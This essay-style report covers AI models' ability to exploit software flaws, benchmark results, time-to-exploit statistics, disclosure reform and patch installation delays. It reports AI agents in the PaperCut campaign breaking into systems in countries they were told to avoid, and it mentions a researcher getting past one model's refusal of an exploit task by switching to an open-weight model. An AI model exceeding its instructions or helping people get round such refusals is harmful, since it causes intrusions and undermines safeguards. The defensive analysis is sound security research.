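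Defenders can also use a model's ability to exploit flaws to decide which ones to fix first. Mythos Preview exploited 91 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited, so a maintainer who tests a flaw with one model learns a good deal about what an attacker could do with the other. A failed attempt is less informative, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging, rightly or wrongly, that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4, by contrast, turned a five-line script that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of V8 into a full exploit, though it failed when Wang and colleagues restored the defenses. A busy maintainer might still easily have filed that script as an ordinary bug.

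The scores rose quickly during the year. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model exploited 42.4% of ExploitGym's flaws, or about 381, compared with 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran its own model without a time limit, so the 381 isn't strictly comparable with Mythos Preview's 157, but OpenAI says the limit makes little difference to a model this fast.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch AI had already noticed this problem in older benchmarks, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored similarly even though Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. Models may also have seen old flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new version using 20 severe V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version. Its score may have fallen because the flaws were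 unfamiliar, but the new tasks also include attacks on official Chrome releases, and some of them may be impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its work, so the improvement on new flaws was large either way. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

All these results come from models without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's standard filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore get much worse results, unless they got around the filters or used an open-weight model. The open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited only four flaws, but its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits.

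SCONE-bench tests whether a model can both find and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money. Cheng and colleagues used 12 real thefts from 2026, all after the models' training data ended, and gave each model eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next model. The dollar total depends heavily on a few contracts that held a lot of money, so it measures potential harm better than skill.

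### Networks that nobody is watching

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

The network had no active defenders, so the agent didn't have to hide. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, an agent that always finished on an unwatched network would finish undetected only 19% of the time.

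Real victims don't always react in time. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. They also cite an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in which an agent worked autonomously.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware without planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category. Both did better on "hard" than on "medium", so the difficulty labels are at best approximate. This test is closer to an attacker's real work than one that starts from a known flaw, but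 it too measures only attack, not repair.

### Putting an attack score beside a repair score

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with stronger and weaker safeguards. The model has scored 78% on ExploitBench and 28.4% on ExploitGym, which test attack, and 19.0% on Endor Labs' security test, which tests repair. These scores don't establish that AI favors attackers, because the tests measure different things. ExploitBench probably counts partial steps on V8 flaws, ExploitGym counts complete exploits, usually with defenses off, and the Endor Labs test covers changes to other programs. Fable's safeguards may also have interfered with legitimate security work. The gap between the two attack scores is larger than the gap between the lower attack score and the repair score, so choosing a different attack test changes the comparison more than switching from attack to repair does.

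Even when a model's attack and repair scores come from the same flaws, they don't show how many of those flaws it could still exploit after patching, and subtracting one score from the other gives no useful quantity. Suppose a model can exploit 40 of 100 flaws and writes sound patches for 90. If the ten bad patches are all for flaws it can't exploit, it has closed every route it could have used, but if they are all for flaws it can exploit, ten routes remain.

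A test with one known flaw per program also leaves out the program's other flaws. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 90. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases from their main score, which makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker would count them as successes. In 31% of Mythos Preview's break-ins, a perfect patch for the assigned flaw would have left open the route it used. That share may be lower for current software, since the test uses old versions with flaws that have since become public.

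A better comparison would use one measure for both sides. The model would attack 100 programs, patch them, and then attack the patched versions after reading its own patches. Suppose it breaks into 40 at first and 6 afterward, and 10 patches break something that users need. The model can then break into 34 fewer programs, but 10 programs need more work. Unlike a patch score alone, this test would expose the flaw in Patch A, because an attacker who read the patch would see at once that a shorter message still works.

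Many maintainers can't run such a check with the best models. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra refused to write exploits even to demonstrate a flaw, although OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders through its Daybreak program. An attacker with a capable open-weight model can write exploits without anyone's approval.

Nor does any patch score cover installation, and even a perfect patch protects only the users who install it.

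## Measuring the time from disclosure to attack

Releasing a patch also gives attackers information. In the file-receiving server example, the patch adds a check on the length the sender states. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the code changed. That narrows the search from the whole program to a few lines and suggests what kind of mistake the programmer made. Keeping the source code secret makes the comparison harder but doesn't prevent it, because customers receive both versions of the finished program.

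Comparing software versions and patches to find a flaw used to take a specialist's time. Models can now do much of this work, and the strongest can often turn a known flaw into an exploit within hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined attack records for this effect. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, The Record, 2026). Google attributed the increase to faster use of dangerous flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. Its analysts thought attackers might find it easier to have AI compare versions, patches and security notices than to search for unknown flaws.

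That explanation fits the numbers but isn't the only possible one. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to more than 10,000 in July and August. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports more direct evidence from November, when Google described an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

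### When a rumor is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, reported in August 2026 that attackers may not need the patch. Open-source developers often discuss a proposed fix in public for a few days and release it within a week or two. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, recounts that Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that seemed to test for one such flaw about ten minutes after the proposed fix appeared. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code.

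The second finding, quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), was more worrying. Madhavapeddy's own agents found the exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, so an attacker with the same hint could have used it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, and Madhavapeddy switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The evidence about the website is weaker than the evidence about the agents. Automatic scanners send suspicious requests to public websites all the time, so the ten minutes could be a coincidence. The agents' success is a single demonstration by an expert who already knew there was something to find, although a rumor gives an attacker the same knowledge.

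A hint helps an attacker by narrowing the search. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a flaw, and a model has a 1% chance of finding it each time it examines that function. An attacker who can run the model 10,000 times and spreads the runs evenly has a 1% chance of success. If a rumor narrows the search to 50 functions, the attacker can examine each one 200 times, and the chance rises to 87%.

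Coordinated disclosure therefore depends on keeping even the existence of a flaw secret, which is harder when there are more reports to handle. Willison also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention.

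### What "time to exploit" measures

The best-known series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. It measures the time between the release of a patch and the first observed exploitation of the flaw (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*). Mandiant averages this over flaws that attackers have exploited. The value is negative when exploitation comes before the patch, so a flaw first exploited ten days before its patch counts as −10.

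The average was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 for 2025. A negative average means that exploitation often began before the patch, so it doesn't measure how long attackers need to study a patch. The average also covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

The average also mixes zero-days with n-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers first used 97 before the patch (zero-days) and 41 after it (n-days). The zero-day share was 70%, up from 61% or 62% in earlier years, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

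A change in the mix of zero-days and n-days can lower the average even if no attacker gets faster. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and n-days an average of 50 days after it. If 60 of 100 exploited flaws are zero-days, the overall average is 8 days after the patch. If 75 are zero-days, it is 2.5 days before the patch. Mandiant's average fell partly for this reason, although Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* says that attacks on n-days were also coming sooner after disclosure. The attack dates are also uncertain, because victims often don't publish when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter.

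AI also can't explain most of the fall, which took place before 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches.

VulnCheck instead measures the time from publication of a flaw's CVE record to the earliest evidence of exploitation, for all flaws newly found to be exploited in a given period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) explains that the publication date stands in for when defenders often learn of the flaw. The table groups the flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by that interval.

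| First evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median time from disclosure to attack fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck still considers early exploitation steady, because about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, close to its figures for 2024 and 2025. But that count combines flaws attacked on or before the day of publication, which fell from an average of 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116, with flaws attacked in the next 31 days, which rose from 40 to 75.

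This supports Google's view that attackers are getting faster at using disclosed flaws, but only modestly, because the counts are small and the number of published CVE records also grew by 45% over the previous six months. The risk of early attack is still low for a typical flaw. VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws implies that roughly 35,000 CVE records came out in the half-year, so the 75 flaws are about two in a thousand.

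Other statistics with similar names can't be compared with these. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, but this partly reflects how quickly CISA updates its list. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports an average of 44 days between public disclosure and observed exploitation, down from 745 five years earlier. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* describes a "Zero-Day Clock" that starts when somebody discovers the flaw and now stands at just over a day. That starting point is doubtful because public records rarely show when anyone first knew of a flaw.

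Suppose attackers first use a flaw on March 1, the maker releases a patch on March 8, the CVE record appears on March 10, and CISA lists the flaw on March 15. Mandiant would record −7 days, VulnCheck would count the flaw as exploited on or before publication, and Rapid7 would record 5 days. Delays in issuing CVE records can distort the results further. Craig-Wood said that GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects, used to take two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. An attack two weeks after a patch could then come before the CVE record and look like an attack before disclosure.

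### Attacks that faster patching can stop

Installing patches faster protects only against n-day attacks, because there is nothing to install before the patch exists. A maker can shorten the zero-day period by writing the patch sooner, but customers waiting for it can only limit access to the vulnerable system, switch it off, or watch for intruders.

The number of exploited zero-days has been fairly stable. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted a record 100 in 2023, and the totals for 2024 and 2025 stayed within the 60 to 100 range that had held for several years. If the growth in 2026 came mainly from n-days, as Google believes, installing patches faster could prevent much of it.

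The same flaw can be exploited both before and after it is patched. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited it after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's average includes only the first exploitation, so it leaves out the later attacks that customers could have prevented by installing the patch. A negative average therefore doesn't mean that patching is pointless.

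### OpenSSH: an attack within nine hours

On November 5, 2026, the developers of OpenSSH, the remote login program, fixed a flaw that let outsiders log in to some computers without a valid password. It affected Alpine Linux and other systems that use a particular library of basic functions. The researcher Özgün Kültekin traced the flaw to a 2016 change in OpenSSH that interacted badly with an older feature of that library. He found the flaw with the help of what he called agent swarms, after testing about 17,600 unusual login attempts on many combinations of the software.

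*OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the first attack came less than nine hours after the CVE record appeared. The security company Previdian saw the attack on a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, and confirmed that an attacker gained full control of it. By the next day, Previdian had counted eight attempts, all from one address against one sensor.

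The case shows that waiting nine hours to install a patch can be too long, but it is weak evidence that AI shortened the time from disclosure to attack. Previdian's founder, Ryan Dewhurst, believes AI is making attackers faster, but he also said this flaw was particularly trivial to exploit. Alpine's notice said an attack needed one connection and worked every time. A person could have read the notice and built the exploit in an afternoon without AI. Eight attempts on a decoy also don't show how many real systems attackers entered.

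### PaperCut: four days, then four hours

The campaign against PaperCut, a print management program, provides much better evidence about automation. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* reconstructs the work of an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
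| August 27, 2026 | PaperCut publishes its security notice. |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the notice and the program's old and new versions. |
| 15:54 | The attacker's system compares the versions and develops exploits. |
| 18:39 | The attacker enters a first real target, in Australia. |
| 21:00 | The attacker has administrator control of that target's whole network. |
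| September 1, 08:30 | Hundreds of agents begin the main campaign. They enter 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. |
| September 2, 15:45 | The last recorded intrusion takes place. |

The attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems were in education. The widely reported figure of under four hours is the time from an empty workspace to the first intrusion, but the patch had been available for four days. An organization that installed it during those four days would have avoided this attacker.

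SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut released its emergency patches. A statistic based on first exploitation would count the case as a zero-day and omit the 440 later intrusions.

GreyNoise credits AI with greater speed and scale. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on files recovered from the attacker's server, reports that AI mainly saved human work and that the exploit technique was not new. The tools could handle up to 200 targets at a time and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. This matters for the defender's dilemma because adding small schools that a skilled intruder would once have ignored takes almost no extra work.

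Automation had limits. The attacker gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organizations, though GreyNoise says this was partly because the attacker hadn't yet followed up on the others. The attacker had also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but the agents broke into systems in several of those countries.

### Two exploited flaws out of 442

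Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI has found, though they should be using many if AI made disclosed flaws so dangerous. Of the 442 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic by November 9, 2026, two (0.45%) have been exploited. In an earlier and broader count, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), close to the 1.4% ratio for all flaws in the first half of the year.

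These numbers are too small to show that Anthropic's flaws are safer than others. With two cases in 442, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%. Google's analysis suggests that AI-discovered flaws are dangerous, since about half of them let an outsider run instructions on the target, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

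Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 61% of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before anyone found evidence of an attack, and 30% for more than a year. Anthropic's project was only seven months old in November. VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, so the count depends heavily on other organizations noticing and reporting attacks.

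Even perfect detection might find few attacks, because attackers have little need for most new flaws. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reject the common assumption that attackers use all flaws about equally, and support their model with two million attack signatures. An attacker with one reliable way into thousands of systems gains little from building a second. Automated attackers seem to behave similarly. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, observed an agent that surveyed ten families of products and looked for popular exploit code that others had published.

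Counting published exploits doesn't solve the problem either. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

The figure of two in 442 also covers only flaws that a defender found and reported, many of which maintainers had patched. It doesn't measure whether AI helps attackers exploit flaws that people found, as in a campaign like the one against PaperCut. One would expect a low count if coordinated disclosure worked, but also if attackers were busy with other flaws.

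### Changing how fixes become public

Shorter secrecy periods are the reform that has progressed furthest, and both Anthropic and Project Zero are moving toward 30 days. Madhavapeddy's experiment strengthens the case for them, because each extra week of secrecy leaves more time for a hint to leak. But a deadline protects users only if it makes the patch arrive sooner.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance per day of finding a given flaw. If maintainers patch 100 such flaws on day 80, the attacker will have found about 33 first. If a shorter deadline moves the patches to day 25, the attacker will have found about 12. But if ten maintainers miss the new deadline, every attacker learns of their flaws before there is a patch. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, an older study, found that exploitation began 98 days earlier on average when exploit code came out before the patch. Shorter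 deadlines therefore make sense for software makers that can keep up, but overloaded volunteers need help or extensions.

Simultaneous release would address the leak that Madhavapeddy observed. Developers would prepare and test the fix in private, then publish the changed code, the finished update and the security notice together. Attackers would no longer have days or weeks to read a fix that users can't yet install. But an open-source project would give up some of the public review that might catch a bad patch.

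Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is released is harder when many organizations distribute the same code. If 50 distributors need advance notice and each has a 1% chance of leaking a hint, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Telling fewer distributors lowers that risk but leaves users of the excluded ones without a patch on release day. OCaml's security team already considers a flaw's severity, how widely people use the software and whether other projects are affected before it agrees to keep a report private. Reserving secrecy for the worst flaws seems sensible because it leaves fewer secrets to protect.

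Making patches less revealing is the least promising of the three. A maintainer can write a vague notice or mix the fix with unrelated changes, which may slow down a human reader. But the PaperCut attacker had both versions of the program and could compare them, and Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough description. A hospital that reads about "minor improvements" has no reason to install the update right away, so a vague notice might delay defenders by several weeks and attackers by only a few hours.

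Madhavapeddy's proposals, as a reader of Schneier's blog summarized them, include private development, continuous release of updates, and "virtual patching", in which a filter in front of a server blocks the attack before the owner has installed the fix. There is some evidence that virtual patching works, since Cloudflare's filter stopped the attacker on at least one server during the PaperCut campaign. A company that runs such filters can protect all its customers at once, without waiting for each to test an update. But a filter may miss a variation of the attack, and it doesn't protect a server that attackers can reach by another route.

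## Getting fixes installed across many institutions

A filter can delay attacks, but the flaw stays on a system until someone installs the patch. Each institution decides when to install it, so a patch that took a day to write can take months to reach everyone who needs it.

We can describe the installation delay by its half-life, the time it takes half of the remaining unpatched systems to install the patch. If the half-life is *h* days, the share still exposed *t* days after release is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). The table is illustrative and assumes a constant half-life.

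| Half-life | Exposed after 9 hours | Exposed on day 5 | Exposed on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 89% | 79% |
| 15 days | 98% | 79% | 63% |
| 1 day | 77% | 3% | 0.1% |

Faster installation can't protect most systems from attacks that start within hours of disclosure. The first recorded attack on the OpenSSH flaw came less than nine hours after disclosure. By then, 99% of systems would still be exposed if the half-life of exposed systems were 30 days, and 77% if it were one day. Reducing exposure to 10% in that time would take a half-life of under three hours.

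Faster installation helps much more when the first attack takes days. With a 30-day half-life, exposure at the first attack rises from 79% to 89% if automation moves that attack from day 10 to day 5. To keep exposure at 79%, defenders have to cut the half-life to 15 days, so installation has to speed up as much as the attackers do.

### The slowest systems

Organizations are slow to install fixes and have recently become slower. Verizon's 2026 annual study of data breaches examined how more than 13,000 organizations handled the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. In 2025 organizations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

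The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the study. It counts instances, each roughly one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that in 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, showed no sign of being repaired.

Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This probably differs from Verizon's 43 days because Qualys times each machine separately, while Verizon times how long an organization takes to patch all of them. An organization that patches 499 machines in nine days and the last one on day 43 would fit both figures. The longer figure is the better guide to risk because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

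A constant half-life also fails to account for the 9%. Suppose 9% of systems never get the patch and the rest follow a half-life of 15.5 days, which reproduces the 35% on day 28. If automation halves that half-life, exposure on day 28 falls from 35% to 16%, but exposure on day 90 falls only from 11% to 9%. Exposure can't fall below 9% until someone deals with the machines that nobody is patching.

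Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so the decline is explained by the workload rather than by AI. Instances in Qualys's records grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Organizations had closed about 343 million of them by day 28, up from about 216 million the year before, but the number still open had more than doubled. Monthly disclosures then roughly doubled during 2026, so the next figures may well be worse.

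Abbasi repeats Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that waits for people to assess and approve each change. The records don't support a fixed limit very well. The share still open on day 28 fell from about 45% to 27% over the first three years, then rose to 35%. Part of the growth in volume could also come from Qualys gaining customers. Qualys sells automated alternatives to having people assess and approve each change.

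These figures combine all sectors, but delays can differ greatly even within one hospital, between its office computers and its scanners. Past incidents give some idea of how long fixes can take to reach hospitals and factories. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted Britain's National Health Service about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, some owners of industrial control systems waited weeks for a fix and others never got one.

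### Seven causes of delay

The hospital in the earlier example took 60 days to install a patch. The table uses invented numbers to divide those 60 days among six causes, and it assumes that the steps happen one after another.

| Cause of delay | Days now | Days with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every affected machine | 6 | 1 |
| Waiting for the supplier's version of the patch | 14 | 7 |
| Testing it with the hospital's other software | 10 | 2 |
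| Getting approval to change a certified device | 7 | 7 |
| Waiting for a time when the system can be off | 15 | 15 |
| Waiting for staff to install it | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 36 |

Approval and the wait for a quiet period take 22 days in both columns. They make up 37% of the delay before automation and 61% afterward.

The seventh cause, an unsupported device, isn't in the table because the wait has no end.

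**Unknown inventory.** An organization can't patch software it doesn't know it is running. In March 2017, the credit agency Equifax learned of a severe flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers entered through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. The company had relied on employees to remember which software ran where, although its own audit had recommended a full inventory years earlier.

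Automation can help a lot here. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, describes how a model could use system logs and network traffic to build an inventory, which probably would have included Equifax's forgotten server. The model could also identify machines that don't use the faulty feature, so staff can patch them later. Attackers make inventories too, and theirs are simpler. Scanning tools can cover nearly the whole public internet in minutes, and an attacker needs to find only some of the vulnerable machines.

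**Suppliers.** Heartbleed had a simple fix, and organizations that ran the affected web servers themselves could install it quickly. But many other products contained those web servers. A factory, for example, had to wait for the maker of its controller to adopt the new version, rebuild the controller's software, test it and send it out. A model can do much of the rebuilding and testing, but only if the supplier uses it.

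Updates need testing because they can break programs that depend on the old behavior, especially programs a company wrote for itself. Models can write tests and run them overnight on a copy of an ordinary server, but a hospital with only one scanner has no second scanner to test on.

A plant that runs day and night may stop for maintenance only twice a year, so staff may have to wait months to install a fix, however quickly it was developed. With spare equipment, they can patch one server while another does its work, without waiting for the next stop.

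**Regulatory approval.** A maker may have certified a medical device or a safety controller in one exact configuration. Before changing the software, the maker has to show that the product still works safely, and some changes may need a regulator's approval. A model can prepare the documents and run the simulations, but the regulator still needs time to decide.

Models can take over routine installation of fixes and help people decide what to do first. But Murphy and Stone note that every company's network is different, so someone has to connect the tools to each one and handle failures. The organizations with the fewest staff are the least able to do this.

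**Unsupported devices.** In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a language that runs a large part of the web, fixed a pair of severe flaws known as PHP2Shell. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, the fixes covered four branches of PHP, but versions 8.1 and older got no official fix. Since PHP is open source, a model might adapt the fix to an old version, though someone would have to test and maintain the result. An adapted fix won't help the owner of a sealed device. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that PHP also runs inside twelve-year-old home routers, network appliances and storage devices, whose owners may not know it is there.

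### Organizations that adopt defenses late

Murphy and Stone call organizations that invest little in security and patch slowly "trailing-edge". Many organizations fit this description. In a 2025 UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

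Their model is an argument about incentives, without equations or fitted data. Skilled attackers have been scarce, so most weakly protected companies have escaped attack, and a year without a break-in gives managers no reason to raise the security budget. Leaving the budget alone can be rational. Suppose more protection would cost a company $50,000 a year and prevent a $2 million break-in. At a 1% annual chance of a break-in, the expected loss is $20,000, which is less than the protection costs. If AI raises the chance to 5%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the protection becomes worth buying.

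Murphy and Stone expect that rise because attacks will depend less on scarce human skill, and because AI removes some of the personal habits investigators use to identify culprits. They doubt that companies can wait for the first attack and then catch up. Many companies attacked at once will compete for the same few security specialists, and modernizing an old network takes years. Equifax had already spent two years on a modernization plan when it was attacked.

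The company also ignores harm to other people. In the example above, suppose a break-in does another $5 million of harm to customers. Even at a 1% chance, the total expected loss is $70,000, so protection was worth $50,000 to society before AI made attacks more likely. Murphy and Stone therefore want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligent security, and to subsidize audits for small firms. They concede that small firms may not know about the legal risk or respond to it.

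They conclude that the offense-defense balance hardly matters to these organizations, because a defensive tool that nobody adopts has no effect. The more relevant question is how much more risk the organizations face. The PaperCut campaign fits this account well, because the agents broke into hundreds of organizations that had not installed an available patch. But one campaign doesn't establish the general surge that Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025, and attack records up to the autumn of 2026 didn't clearly show one.

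Some of their advice takes little effort to follow. They suggest giving one senior person the authority to approve urgent changes, and measuring how long each patch takes to reach every affected machine. That measurement would reveal slow cases that don't show up in an average.

### Letting the supplier install the fix

Software suppliers can install patches for organizations that would otherwise install them late. When a company uses email or accounting software that runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier installs the patch once for everyone. Automatic updates do much the same for phones, browsers and office computers. Murphy and Stone themselves say that cloud suppliers repair flaws much faster than customers who run their own copies, and that late adopters benefit when their suppliers improve.

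Suppose 80% of systems update automatically, and the number still unpatched halves every day. The other 20% wait for their owners to install updates, and the number unpatched halves every 60 days. Ten days after a fix is released, about 18% of all systems are still exposed, nearly all of them in the second group. If every system had waited for its owner, 89% would be exposed. Moving systems to automatic updates reduces exposure far more than persuading slow owners to update slightly sooner.

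Central installation is the strongest reason to think that shared automation could help even badly run organizations, since their suppliers have the staff and money to use it. But central installation doesn't reach everything. A school can move its email to the cloud, but its door locks and heating controls stay in the building, as does the program a former employee wrote to connect them.

Central updates also spread mistakes more widely. If 1,000 companies each install a patch by hand, one company's mistake causes an outage only at that company, whereas a supplier's mistake in a central update can cause outages at all 1,000 on the same morning. Suppliers can limit this by sending an update to a small share of customers first and watching for failures. The remaining customers stay exposed for a few more hours, but most avoid the effects of an obvious mistake.

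### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed how much damage a faulty change can do. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) described the failures in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft's email and workplace services, worldwide | In part, a failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix |
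| November 13 | A Federal Aviation Administration network; flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Urgent patching, or routine maintenance |

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patching after the PHP alert and said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if staff installed the patches during a planned shutdown. The government and the affected companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. In a separate incident, attackers breached an unclassified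 system at the CIA.

Only the NSA case has been officially attributed to a hurried security patch, so the cluster as a whole isn't evidence that such patches are breaking computers around the world. Microsoft didn't disclose the purpose of its network fix, which it had begun installing in the summer. The Microsoft case is more useful as a warning about testing, because the defect stayed hidden for months and a week of tests might not have found it.

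Government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution against a vulnerability in PHP, as Censys' *PHP2Shell* recounts, and banks in Japan did the same. ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued* (2026) estimated that 70% of websites rely on PHP. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding the vulnerability, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026). Attack attempts began four days before the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

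The attacks turned out to be hard to carry out. On October 22, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. SC Media UK later reported successful exploitation in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Some of the shutdowns look excessive in hindsight, but at least two security firms apparently had working exploits that they kept private, and nobody deciding whether to shut down on the day of the patch could know how long criminals would need to build their own.

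How quickly to install a patch depends on the chance of attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers. Installing a patch immediately breaks ten of them, and testing it for a week first cuts that to two. If attackers get into 0.1% of the unpatched servers each day, the week of testing leads to about seven break-ins. If a break-in does as much harm as ten broken servers, the company should install the patch immediately. But if the daily rate is 0.001%, less than a tenth of a break-in is expected during the week, and testing is the better choice. Installing every patch immediately would be wrong for most flaws, since attackers never use most of them.

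### Government deadlines

US policy now follows this reasoning. In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ordered civilian federal agencies to set the deadline for each repair based on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the list of known exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether an attack gives total or only partial control. In announcing the order, CISA (2026) noted that AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from December 7, 2026.

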